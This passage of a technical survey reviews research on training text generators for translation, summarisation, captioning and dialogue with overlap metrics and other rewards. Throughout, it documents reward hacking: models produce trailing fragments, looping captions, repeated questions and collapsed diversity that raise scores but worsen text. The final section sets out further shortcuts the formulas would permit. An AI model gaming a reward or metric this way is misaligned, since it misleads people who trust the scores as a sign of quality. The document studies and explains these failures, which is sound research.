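### The optimum and the trained model

All of this describes the best policy for a given reward. It doesn't establish that training will find that policy. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable score $\theta_y$ per output and converts these scores to probabilities with a softmax, the gradient for an output is

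$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = p(y)\,\big(\bar{s}(y) - J\big)$$

An output that the policy almost never produces therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however high its reward. If "i am going to the" has a probability of one in a million, a run that draws 100,000 samples for the prompt will probably never score it. "Cinema" and "gym" will come up constantly, and the policy can settle on them long before the fragment is sampled. Many runs also stop early, and some algorithms optimise something other than the plain average reward. GRPO, for instance, rescales the rewards within each group of samples.

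The outcome is harder to predict for a neural network because it has no separate score for each output. An update that raises the probability of ending a sentence early in one context can raise it in others, so a fragment may become common even if the policy had not sampled that exact fragment before. The derivation gives the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but how far the model moves depends on where it starts, which outputs it samples and how long it trains.

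## Training on word overlap in translation, summarisation and captioning

Only experiments can show how far a real model moves towards the highest-scoring text, and whether readers mind. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups trained text generators on overlap rewards, compared them with the same generators trained on likelihood alone (cross-entropy loss), and in most cases asked people to rate the results. Most developers who train language models by reinforcement learning now instead use reward models, which learn from human preferences, or automatic checks for tasks with a verifiable answer, although BLEUBERI used BLEU as a reward for chat models in 2025. The older experiments are still useful because their rewards are simple formulas, so one can often trace a defect in the text to a particular term.

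### Better BLEU, same ratings

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a large network on 36 million English–French sentence pairs. Once cross-entropy training had converged, they refined the model with reinforcement learning for about three more days. They considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences, so the reward was a variant they called GLEU, which counts all runs of one to four tokens and takes the lower of precision and recall:

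$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right)$$

A short, safe output has poor recall and a long or repetitive one has poor precision, so neither gets a high score. Wu and colleagues also kept the likelihood in the objective, with a weight of 0.017 against 1 for the reward, and stopped training when BLEU on a development set no longer improved.

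Reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the English–French test set from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. On English–German, with 5 million sentence pairs, BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set. The human evaluation used a system that combined eight English–French models and reached a BLEU of 40.35 without reinforcement learning and 41.16 with it. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average score was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after.

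Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too slight for readers to notice, or that BLEU does not match what readers value. An older phrase-based translator in the same evaluation had a BLEU of 37.0 and an average rating of 3.87. The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14. This is only a rough guide, because BLEU is unreliable across different types of system. A real gain of a few hundredths would be hard to detect in 500 sentences. The ratings also show no sign that reinforcement learning made the translations worse.

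Better search could also have produced some of the BLEU gain that Wu and colleagues got from reinforcement learning. Two adjustments to beam search, one for length and one for covering the whole source sentence, raised the likelihood-trained model's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the development set. After reinforcement learning, the same adjustments added only 0.2, from 32.0 to 32.2. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the reward having already taught the model to translate the full sentence and no more. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search but 0.8 with the adjustments.

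The ratings cast doubt on whether the method improved translation or just BLEU scores, so the researchers left it out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger datasets. The GLEU reward therefore did not contribute to the 60 per cent reduction in translation errors reported in the paper's abstract.

An overlap reward probably does the least harm in translation, and GLEU's balance of precision and recall, the likelihood term and the early stop would all have limited that harm further.

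### Summaries that trail off

A news article can be summarised in many more ways than a sentence can be translated. Paulus and colleagues trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles averaging 632 tokens, with reference summaries averaging 53. They started from a model trained to maximise likelihood, then continued training with either a ROUGE-L reward alone or a mixture of reward and likelihood. For each of 100 test articles, five people then rated the summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had written each one.

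| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores had the worst ratings for both readability and relevance. Its relevance rating fell less than its readability rating, but it still fell, even though ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a summary has the right content.

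The most common fault was short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of an article on Formula One opens with a good sentence about the driver Jenson Button but later has fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It ends with single words such as "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood model's summary of the same article and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

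A short calculation suggests why the reward favours such endings. Let $F$ be the ROUGE-L score of a summary $y$ against a reference $r$, as the balance of precision and recall, and let $h$ be the probability that one more word extends the longest shared sequence. Adding the word changes the expected score by

$$\Delta = \frac{2h - F}{|y| + |r| + 1}$$

which is positive whenever $h > F/2$. At the trained model's ROUGE-L of about 0.39, a word is worth adding if it has better than a one-in-five chance of matching. A common word such as "in" may well clear that bar without being part of a sentence. The bar is also lowest when the summary is poor, so a model that has matched little of the reference has the most to gain from adding loose words.

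ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, was no better as a reward. Paulus and colleagues found that training on it produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. Because they blocked repeated trigrams, any repetitive loops would not have shown up in the summaries.

### Mixing likelihood with the reward

Paulus and colleagues reasoned that ROUGE measures overlap, while a language model comes closer to measuring readability. The cross-entropy loss trains a language model, so they expected it to keep the text natural. In the mixed run, they weighted the reward loss at $\gamma = 0.9984$ and the cross-entropy loss at 0.0016.

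It may seem odd that so small a weight could matter. Take a single decision at the end of a summary, where the model can either stop, as all the references do at that point, or add a stray word that raises the expected reward by $\delta$. If $p$ is the probability of adding the word, the mixed objective is, apart from a constant,

$$\gamma\,\delta\,p + (1-\gamma)\log(1-p)$$

The best value of $p$ is zero if $\delta$ is at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and $1 - (1-\gamma)/(\gamma\delta)$ otherwise. With the weights that Paulus and colleagues used, the threshold for $\delta$ is 0.0016. If the summary and reference have 53 tokens each and ROUGE-L is 0.39, a stray word needs about a 28 per cent chance of a match, up from about 20 per cent without the threshold.

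The likelihood term therefore determines the outcome when the options earn nearly the same reward, as is probably true of many broken endings. Words with a high chance of matching are still worth adding, so the calculation explains only part of the recovery from 4.18 to 7.04. The cross-entropy updates probably also contributed, because they kept training the same network on complete sentences.

The mixed model improved grammar more than factual accuracy. In the Formula One example, it wrote that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is wrong in several ways. Raters scored how well written each summary was and how well it captured the important parts of the article, so they did not directly check for false statements.

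Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the mixed loss for all their reinforcement-learning runs to keep the summaries readable. A plain ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 39.41 to 39.99. They then tried two other rewards. The first was a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to words a classifier marks as important. The second was the probability, according to another classifier, that each sentence of the summary follows from the reference. Very short sentences scored misleadingly high on the second reward, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied it by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's.

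In 100 comparisons with an earlier likelihood-trained system, raters preferred the model trained on both new rewards for relevance (55 to 34) and readability (54 to 33). Pasunuru and Bansal did not include the ROUGE-only model in this comparison, so the ratings can't show whether readers would notice a modest ROUGE gain under a mixed loss.

A mixed loss does not always keep the text readable. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, applied a ROUGE-L reward to a different summariser, also with a mixed loss. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 in ratings by three English speakers on 50 articles. The summaries typically began well and then drifted into nonsense. ROUGE-2 also fell, from 17.78 to 16.30, so the summaries matched the references better on single words but worse on word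 pairs, which depend on order.

Scialom and colleagues proposed rewards based on question answering. They made each question by hiding a name in a sentence, then measured how confidently a separate question-answering model recovered the name from the summary. Training on a combination of ROUGE-L and two such scores gave a readability of 6.96 and a relevance of 6.21, compared with 7.07 and 5.82 for the original model. Weighting the three scores equally, which increased ROUGE-L's share, lowered readability to 5.94.

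They concluded that a better reward needs less weight on likelihood, since their best results came with $\gamma = 0.5$. But $\gamma$ multiplies the reward loss, so this setting gives likelihood about 300 times its weight in the mixed run by Paulus and colleagues. They did not report the value for their ROUGE-only run. If it was close to 0.9984, some of the difference in readability could come from the greater weight on likelihood rather than the questions.

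### Looping captions and two tests of a metric

Captioning researchers hoped that a better metric would solve the problem. SPICE, which compares the facts in a caption with those in the references, agreed with human ratings better than BLEU, ROUGE or CIDEr did. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) therefore trained a captioner on SPICE, using COCO, a collection of photographs with at least five human captions each. The method estimated the value of each word by sampling several ways to finish the caption and averaging their rewards. Unlike MIXER, it used likelihood training only to prepare the starting model.

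The SPICE-trained model's caption for a photograph of a fire engine includes "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". It breaks off mid-phrase at the maximum length of 30 words.

SPICE has no term that discourages this. It scores a set of facts, which holds each fact only once, so a second "bus on the street" does not lower the score. Adding a new fact can help even when it is probably wrong. Because SPICE balances precision and recall in the same way as the ROUGE-L score above, adding a fact raises the expected score if its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. At a SPICE score of 0.2, that threshold is one in ten. SPICE therefore encourages the model to keep naming things, and does not penalise it for repeating itself when it has nothing new to name.

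Liu and colleagues then trained on SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. The loops disappeared from their examples, probably because CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr in their results, discourages repetition. For comparison they trained another model on a weighted combination of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, the standard COCO metrics. The SPIDEr model scored lower on all seven measures in their results, for example 0.322 against 0.332 on BLEU-4 and 1.000 against 1.013 on CIDEr-D. (SPICE itself was not one of the seven.)

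Human raters reversed the order, preferring SPIDEr training to training on the combined metrics. Three people rated each caption for 492 photographs as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. SPIDEr training produced 4 percentage points more captions that were "not bad", a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. Both methods beat likelihood training, for which 38 per cent of captions were "not bad". All three were far below captions written by people, 87 per cent of which were "not bad" in a separate sample of 505.

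These ratings are the best evidence in this group of experiments that an overlap reward can improve text for readers. However, the instructions defined an "okay" caption as one that gets some of the main objects right but "is not specific to the image", so a bland caption could count as a success. The definitions concerned content and did not mention grammar. There was also no run on a constant reward, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from the metric and how much from further training on the model's own samples.

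Liu and colleagues left the SPICE-only model out of the rater study because its captions were so poor. The evidence against SPICE as a reward is therefore limited to examples and their own judgement, although the examples are convincing.

From this they drew two tests for a metric. It should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those captions. In their view, SPICE passes the first test and fails the second. The standard metrics have trouble even with the first, since human captions scored lower on them than captions from the winning systems in a 2015 COCO contest, although people were still much better at the task.

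Researchers usually validate a metric by its correlation with human ratings, which addresses only the first test. The rated captions come from people and existing systems, and nearly all are free of loops. Among these captions, a high SPICE score does go with a good caption. The second test concerns every caption a policy could produce, including kinds that nothing led earlier systems to write, and the correlation provides no information about captions outside the rated sample.

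The correlation between scores and ratings can stay high even when the sample contains a bad case. If scores and ratings agree perfectly on 999 captions, adding one looping caption with a score four standard deviations above the average and a rating three below lowers the correlation only to about 0.98. A correlation averages over the whole sample, so one caption in a thousand hardly affects it, but a policy that maximises the score will learn to produce that caption.

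A sample comes closer to the second test if it includes text from a model trained on the metric. Paulus and colleagues had people rate such a sample of summaries, and Scialom and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's rank correlation with those ratings was only 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance. The direct check is to train on the metric and have people rate the output, as Liu and colleagues did for SPIDEr. Even then, a pass applies only to the model and amount of training tested, since a longer run or a stronger model may produce high-scoring captions that the first one did not.

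### Captions that stop at "with a"

CIDEr, which Liu and colleagues relied on to keep captions fluent, did not do so when it was the only reward. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained captioners on CIDEr with the self-critical method and found that 46.4 per cent of the captions ended in a fragment such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". The rate was 43.7 per cent for a version with attention, which lets the network focus on different parts of the photograph for each word. Before reinforcement learning, the rate was zero for both models.

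One caption reads "a tall building with a clock tower with a". Its CIDEr score is 160.1, far above the model's average of about 102. To measure what the endings were worth, Guo and colleagues cut them off and scored the captions again:

| Model | CIDEr, likelihood only | CIDEr, after CIDEr training | CIDEr, endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

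Nearly half of the apparent gain came from the fragments. The rest remained when the fragments were removed, but METEOR, which Guo and colleagues had not trained on, was then lower than for the likelihood-trained models (24.1 against 24.8 for the models with attention).

The fragment is the caption equivalent of "i am going to the". Many references contain "with a" or "on a" somewhere, but the noun that should follow is much harder to guess. The extra words also bring a short caption closer to the references in length.

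To fix this problem, Guo and colleagues allowed a word during training only if it completed a three- or four-word sequence that appeared at least five times in the training captions. Since people do not end captions with "on a", the model could no longer stop there. The average number of permitted next words fell from more than 9,000 to 56, and the bad endings disappeared. With four-word sequences and attention, the model scored 102.0 on CIDEr, slightly above the 100.8 for the trimmed captions.

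A second version used a small neural language model to decide which words were allowed. It produced no fragments and scored 105.9 on the same data, as high as the unrestricted model. But on the public COCO test server, its CIDEr score was only 104.3, while the unrestricted model scored 109.3 even though 72.7 per cent of its captions ended in fragments.

Ten volunteers compared captions from the four-word version and the unrestricted model for 200 photographs. They preferred the four-word version in 400 of the 1,000 judgements and the unrestricted model in 251, with 349 ties. Guo and colleagues had also changed the training procedure to sample ten captions at a time and learn from the best one, so the endings alone may not explain the preference.

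### One caption for every sample

Both of the tests that Liu and colleagues set apply to one caption at a time, so a captioner could pass them and still produce the same sentence whenever it described a given photograph. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, looked for this kind of sameness. They generated ten captions for each of 5,000 photographs and calculated the CIDEr similarity between every pair of captions for the same photograph. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the resulting table for $m$ captions, they derived a diversity score:

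$$\text{div} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

The score is 0 if all the captions are identical and 1 if they have no n-grams in common. Two captions with a similarity of 0.5 get 0.66.

They preferred this to a version of Self-BLEU because BLEU pools the other captions before it counts matches. The set "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing" therefore gets the same score as three copies of "zebras grazing". When people rated the diversity of caption sets for 100 photographs, the new score correlated with their ratings at 0.62, compared with 0.59 for the BLEU-based measure. The advantage is small, and both measures leave much of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

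Random samples from a captioner trained on likelihood were nearly always completely different. After the same network was trained on CIDEr, they were almost always identical, and its vocabulary had shrunk drastically. The derivation of the optimal policy predicts this collapse when a reward is optimised without regularisation. Some loss of diversity was an improvement, however, because the likelihood model's variety was partly noise, with many samples off-topic or not fluent. The sensible target is therefore the variety of human captions rather than maximum variety.

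Wang and Chan varied the weight of the CIDEr reward relative to the cross-entropy loss. Larger weights gave higher CIDEr scores but less diverse captions. They tried weights from 0 to 20, and a weight of 5 brought the model closest to human captions on CIDEr and diversity together.

The cross-entropy loss preserves variety well because it heavily penalises the model for giving a very low probability to anything people write. Suppose people write two captions equally often and one has an expected reward 0.1 higher than the other. If the likelihood has a weight of 0.01 and the reward a weight of 1, the optimal policy still produces the lower-scoring caption about 5 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ instead, and a starting model that gives the two captions equal probability, the optimal policy produces it less than 0.005 per cent of the time.

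Wang and Chan also added a retrieval reward, which is high when another model can pick out the right photograph from the caption. This encouraged distinctive words, and a moderate weight slightly improved both diversity and CIDEr. With a very large weight, the captioner began to repeat the distinctive words, because the retrieval model relied on them. Their two main measures, accuracy and diversity, were both calculated with CIDEr and would not necessarily reveal a problem with fluency, since a caption that ends in "with a" can score well on CIDEr.

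## Reinforcement learning in open-ended dialogue

The neural chatbots of the mid-2010s were trained only by maximum likelihood on pairs of messages and replies, without a reward, yet they gave dull replies such as "I don't know" to all kinds of messages. Dull replies after reinforcement learning may therefore come from the initial model rather than the reward. Only a comparison with the initial model can show whether the reward made them more common.

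### Why likelihood training leads to "I don't know"

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports that four stock sentences, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 per cent of the replies from a chatbot trained on film subtitles. Only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

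These chatbots said "I don't know" more often than people do partly because they used beam search, which looks for the single most probable reply. A model that had learned the distribution of human replies would say it as rarely as people do if it sampled from that distribution. Suppose 3 per cent of people answer "how old are you?" with "I don't know" and everyone else gives one of several hundred answers, such as "twenty-five" or "I'm 30 next week", none with a probability above 1 per cent. "I don't know" is then the most probable reply, so a perfect search would return it every time.

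The subtitle model ranked "I don't know" first for this question, with an average log-probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five". A second chatbot, which Li, Galley and colleagues trained on Twitter conversations, gave more varied replies when the search was less thorough. Its distinct-1 was 0.032 with greedy search and 0.023 with a beam of 200 candidates.

The model's probabilities can also be wrong. In *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people wrote but has no direct penalty for giving probability to a reply that nobody would write. This explanation is incomplete, because probabilities sum to one. Giving probability to unsuitable replies takes it from suitable ones, and the loss is still lowest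 when the model matches the distribution of human replies exactly. The asymmetry matters when the model can't tell which replies suit the message. A phrase that fits many messages is then a safe guess. In the extreme case, a network that ignored the message would learn only how common each reply is overall, and stock phrases are the most common.

### The mutual-information remedy

Li, Galley and colleagues kept likelihood training and changed the rule for choosing a reply. Instead of the most probable reply $y$ to a message $x$, their system looks for

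$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big\{ \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y) \big\}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the reply without any message. With $\lambda = 1$, the quantity in brackets is the mutual information between the message and the reply, or how much more likely the reply becomes once the message is known.

Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.03 after "how old are you?" and 0.005 overall, while "twenty-five" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.00001 overall. The question makes the first reply 6 times as likely and the second 1,000 times as likely. "Twenty-five" scores higher if $\lambda$ is above $\ln 3 / \ln 500$, or about 0.18.

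By Bayes' theorem, $\log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid y)$. Substituting this and dropping $\log p(x)$, which is the same for every reply, gives an equivalent rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big\{ (1-\lambda) \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) \big\}$$

The second term is high when the message is easy to guess from the reply. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about age, whereas "I don't know" could follow almost any message.

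The two rules are mathematically equivalent but fail differently in practice. Subtracting $\log p(y)$ penalises ordinary fluent language along with stock phrases, and the system began to choose ungrammatical replies. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. The other rule uses $p(x \mid y)$, which can be computed only for a finished reply, so they generated candidates by ordinary beam search and reranked them. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that this approach requires a second, reversed model and a varied list of candidates. On the subtitle data the candidates were mostly dull, and reranking raised distinct-1 only from 0.0056 to 0.0103, while the subtraction rule reached 0.0184.

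On Twitter, reranking raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.051. In paired comparisons on 1,000 messages, with five judges each, the reranked replies beat ordinary beam search by an average of 0.11 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.14). Judges were asked to prefer replies that were specific to the message, so the result shows a gain in specificity but not necessarily in overall quality. A varied vocabulary was not enough to make good replies, since an older system based on phrase translation had a distinct-1 of 0.098, nearly twice as high, yet lost to reranking by 0.29.

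In the Twitter experiment, Li, Galley and colleagues also optimised BLEU on a very small scale, choosing $\lambda$ and a weight on reply length to maximise it on development data. BLEU rose from 4.31 to 5.22 and the replies became more varied. With only two numbers to adjust and a fixed list of candidates, little could go wrong. The test conversations also had several references each, and the researchers who assembled them had partly selected for interesting replies, so a dull reply had little to match. Whether BLEU favours dull replies therefore depends partly on the references.

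### One recorded reply as the target

Most conversation data has a single reference for each message. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether closeness to that reference indicates a good reply. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from an Ubuntu technical support forum, with five candidate replies to each: a random one, one from each of three dialogue systems, and a new one by a human annotator. Twenty-five volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it was. The analysis left out two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest. The rank correlations with the ratings were:

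| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word matches | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word matches | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching of word embeddings | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. Greedy matching pairs each word with its nearest neighbour in the other text. It is a forerunner of BERTScore but, unlike BERTScore, gives a word the same vector in every context.

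The highest correlation with human ratings, 0.36, is based on only 100 replies, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.52. The true uncertainty is larger because the replies come in groups of five. The correlation fell to 0.20 when Liu, Lowe and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words, so some of the agreement came from material with little meaning. BLEU also depended on length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average two-word BLEU of 0.074, compared with 0.042 for the others, although people rated the two groups almost equally (2.66 and 2.57).

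BLEU-4 was practically zero for all but four replies. A policy trained on it would get no useful signal from most of its samples, apart from whatever the smoothing added.

In one of the paper's examples, a friend suggests going to see a film. The recorded reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of zero. A sensible reply to an invitation can either accept or decline, so a score against a single reference depends largely on luck, as it did with the five replies about tonight's plans.

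Embedding similarity can detect a paraphrase of the reference reply but not a different valid answer, and it can score a bad reply highly. When someone wrote that they had never felt sadder, the reply "i'm just so happy for you" received high embedding scores, probably because "happy" is close to "welcome" in the reference reply. Liu, Lowe and colleagues describe these scores as measures of whether a reply is on topic.

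The study did not train any model on the scores, so it can't show what such training would produce. People had written four of the five candidate replies for each conversation, so the volunteers did not rate fluency. The sample therefore contains few of the broken or looping replies that a policy might learn. SPICE looked safe as a reward for captions because of the same gap.

### Rewards for a good conversation

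Much of the early work on reinforcement learning for open conversation avoided the problem by using rewards that need no reference. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and scored each turn $y$ in three ways:

- Ease of answering is the average of $-\log p(s \mid y)$, per word, over eight dull replies $s$ such as "I have no idea". It is high when the other speaker is unlikely to give a dull answer.
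- New information is $-\log \cos(h, h')$, where $h$ and $h'$ are embeddings of two consecutive turns by the same speaker.
- Coherence is the log-probability of the turn given the two before it, plus the log-probability of the preceding turn given this one, each divided by length.

Coherence had a weight of 0.5, and the others had weights of 0.25 each. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning with mutual information as its reward.

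The reinforcement learning model had a distinct-1 score of 0.017, compared with 0.011 for the earlier mutual-information system and 0.0062 for the original likelihood model. Judges saw little difference between single replies, preferring the new model's 40 per cent of the time and the mutual-information system's 36 per cent. They found the new model's replies easier to answer, by 52 per cent to 23, and preferred its simulated five-turn conversations by 72 per cent to 12. Its BLEU score against single references was lower, at 1.28 compared with 1.44, so a researcher choosing between the two systems by overlap with recorded replies would have picked the one whose conversations people liked less.

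Zhang and colleagues rewarded a reply for its similarity to the message it answered. One version used the cosine between the two texts' average word embeddings. Two others used networks trained to tell the real reply to a message from replies to other messages, and a fourth used the probability of the message given the reply. Raters graded replies to posts from the Chinese site Weibo from 1 (not fluent or illogical) to 5 (like a real person). The likelihood-trained model averaged 2.78, compared with 3.08 for the cosine reward and 3.30 for the probability reward. With the cosine reward, distinct-2 rose from 5.03 to 5.68 and distinct-1 barely changed. An existing mutual-information method scored 3.2, so the cosine was not the best way to make replies specific.

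The case for the cosine reward was weak from the start. In a sample of 300 posts with generated replies, the average similarity (times 100) for replies graded 1 to 5 was 60.2, 57.4, 60.3, 62.1 and 66.4, respectively. Zhang and colleagues took this as agreement with human judgement. But incoherent replies were as similar to their messages as fluent, weakly related ones, so the reward does not protect against a loss of fluency.

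Srinivasan, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with External Rewards*, combined rewards for ease of answering, coherence and matching the emotional tone of the input. They also used an external reward, from a classifier trained on Yelp votes to recognise useful reviews, but only for generating reviews and not for film dialogue. Human raters gave the dialogue model 1.49 out of 2 for grammar and coherence and 1.41 for natural flow, compared with 1.45 and 1.31 for an earlier emotional chatbot. They did not rate the same model without reinforcement learning, and the paper gives no diversity scores for that version. The evidence of improvement over the starting model therefore comes from automatic metrics, such as a rise in BLEU from 0.15 to 0.38 on film dialogue, and BLEU is a poor guide to the quality of replies.

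Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed comparison in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*. They started from a chatbot trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations and had it talk to a fixed copy of itself. In separate runs, they trained it on each of five rewards: similarity to the other speaker's words, positive sentiment, low toxicity, asking questions, and a penalty for repeating words from its own earlier turns. They also compared two training methods. Word-level training is ordinary REINFORCE. Reply-level training also adjusts the distribution of a vector that the chatbot draws for each reply before it chooses any words.

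People recruited online then chatted freely with the bots for at least three turns and rated them from 1 to 7. Contingency is how far the bot's replies depended on what the user had said. In each cell, the first figure is for word-level training and the second for reply-level training:

| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.71 / 2.51 | 3.86 / 3.67 | 2.73 / 2.22 |
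| Positive sentiment | 2.80 / 2.72 | 3.90 / 4.32 | 2.43 / 2.50 |
| Low toxicity | 2.71 / 2.76 | 4.06 / 4.34 | 2.55 / 2.64 |
| Less repetition | 2.74 / 3.00 | 4.28 / 4.41 | 2.30 / 2.84 |
| Asking questions | 2.39 / 3.27 | 2.45 / 4.47 | 2.31 / 2.88 |

The starting model was rated 2.84 for quality, 4.43 for diversity and 2.47 for contingency. These ratings come from a separate study, so small differences from them mean little. Only two of the ten bots were rated above 2.84 for quality. The repetition penalty did not clearly make conversations more diverse than the starting model's.

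### Shortcuts that researchers observed

The question reward was the easiest to exploit because it requires only a question word and a question mark. The bot trained at the word level soon learned to repeat a single question. It earned more of the reward than the reply-level bot, but people gave it the lowest ratings for quality and diversity in the study. They also had the longest chats with it, at 12.98 compared with 10.66 to 12.36 for the others, so it ranked highest on a measure that Saleh and colleagues treat as a sign of engagement.

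With reply-level training, the same reward produced the highest-rated bot. Training therefore doesn't necessarily find a shortcut in the reward, and here the training method mattered more than which of the five rewards was used.

A less obvious problem with the similarity reward was that it evidently did not match people's judgments of contingency, or how well a reply responds to what they said. Reply-level training raised the similarity reward more than word-level training did, yet people rated the contingency of its replies at 2.22, the lowest in the table. A separate Transformer model trained on likelihood also had high similarity scores, but it was repetitive and people rated its contingency poorly.

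In the simulated conversations of Li, Monroe and colleagues, two copies of the chatbot sometimes looped through three lines: "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." The new-information reward compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous turn. Because the speakers alternate, those two turns are always different lines in this loop, so the reward never penalizes the repetition. Li, Monroe and colleagues attributed such loops to the short history that the model takes into account.

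The model also tended to end its replies with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?", which made them easier to answer and which the judges evidently did not mind. It sometimes changed to a less relevant topic, which the paper attributes to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. The formula for rewarding new information supports this explanation. Lowering the cosine between consecutive turns from 0.1 to 0.01 earns as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.1, so the reward keeps growing even when two turns already have almost nothing in common.

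Zhang and colleagues trained one dialogue model with a cosine similarity reward and another with a reward from a matching network. For a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade, the matching-network model replied "Wade, Wade, Wade", while the cosine model replied "Wade is not alone". The matching network had learned from real replies, with real replies to other posts as its bad examples, so nothing in its training penalized repetition. One example can't show how common the problem was.

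An example from Srinivasan and colleagues suggests another shortcut, although they present it as a success. The input review praises the staff and service at a shooting range. The likelihood-trained model replies "I don't understand." The model trained with reinforcement learning writes several cheerful sentences about a limited menu and the freshness of the meal. The second reply matches the review's tone and is much longer than the first, but its content would suit almost any restaurant and is unrelated to the review.

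### Shortcuts that the formulas predict

The most obvious way to exploit a reward based on similarity to the message is to repeat the message. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often their models did this, and their diversity scores would not have detected it, because a chatbot that copies every message has a distinct-n as high as that of the messages themselves. Widespread copying is unlikely, since the examples in the paper contain no copies and the human grades rose. The starting model probably gave exact copies such a low probability that training seldom sampled one to reward. A simple check would be to measure how many n-grams each reply shares with its message, before and after training.

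Averaging word embeddings also allows the repetition that the matching network produced. Apart from punctuation, "Wade, Wade, Wade" has the same average vector as "Wade", so the cosine reward does not penalize the repetition. If the name is the word most similar to the post, adding other words can only lower the score.

The repetition penalty that Saleh and colleagues used also misses some repetition. It excludes question words and common function words, so a bot could ask "what do you do?" at every turn with almost no penalty. It also applies only within a single conversation, so a bot could have the same conversation with every user without penalty, and users who each chatted with it once would not notice.

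Some rewards do not depend on the input message. A classifier that judges only whether a review looks useful gives a review the same score whatever the input, so the best policy for this reward alone is to write one highly rated review every time. Similarly, any inoffensive sentence satisfies a toxicity penalty, including "I don't know". Saleh and colleagues found that their penalty cut swearing from 1.5 per cent of replies to less than 0.5 per cent, while diversity ratings remained fairly high. The runs may have been too short for the policy to collapse to a single reply, or the penalty may have changed the policy little because most of its replies were already inoffensive.

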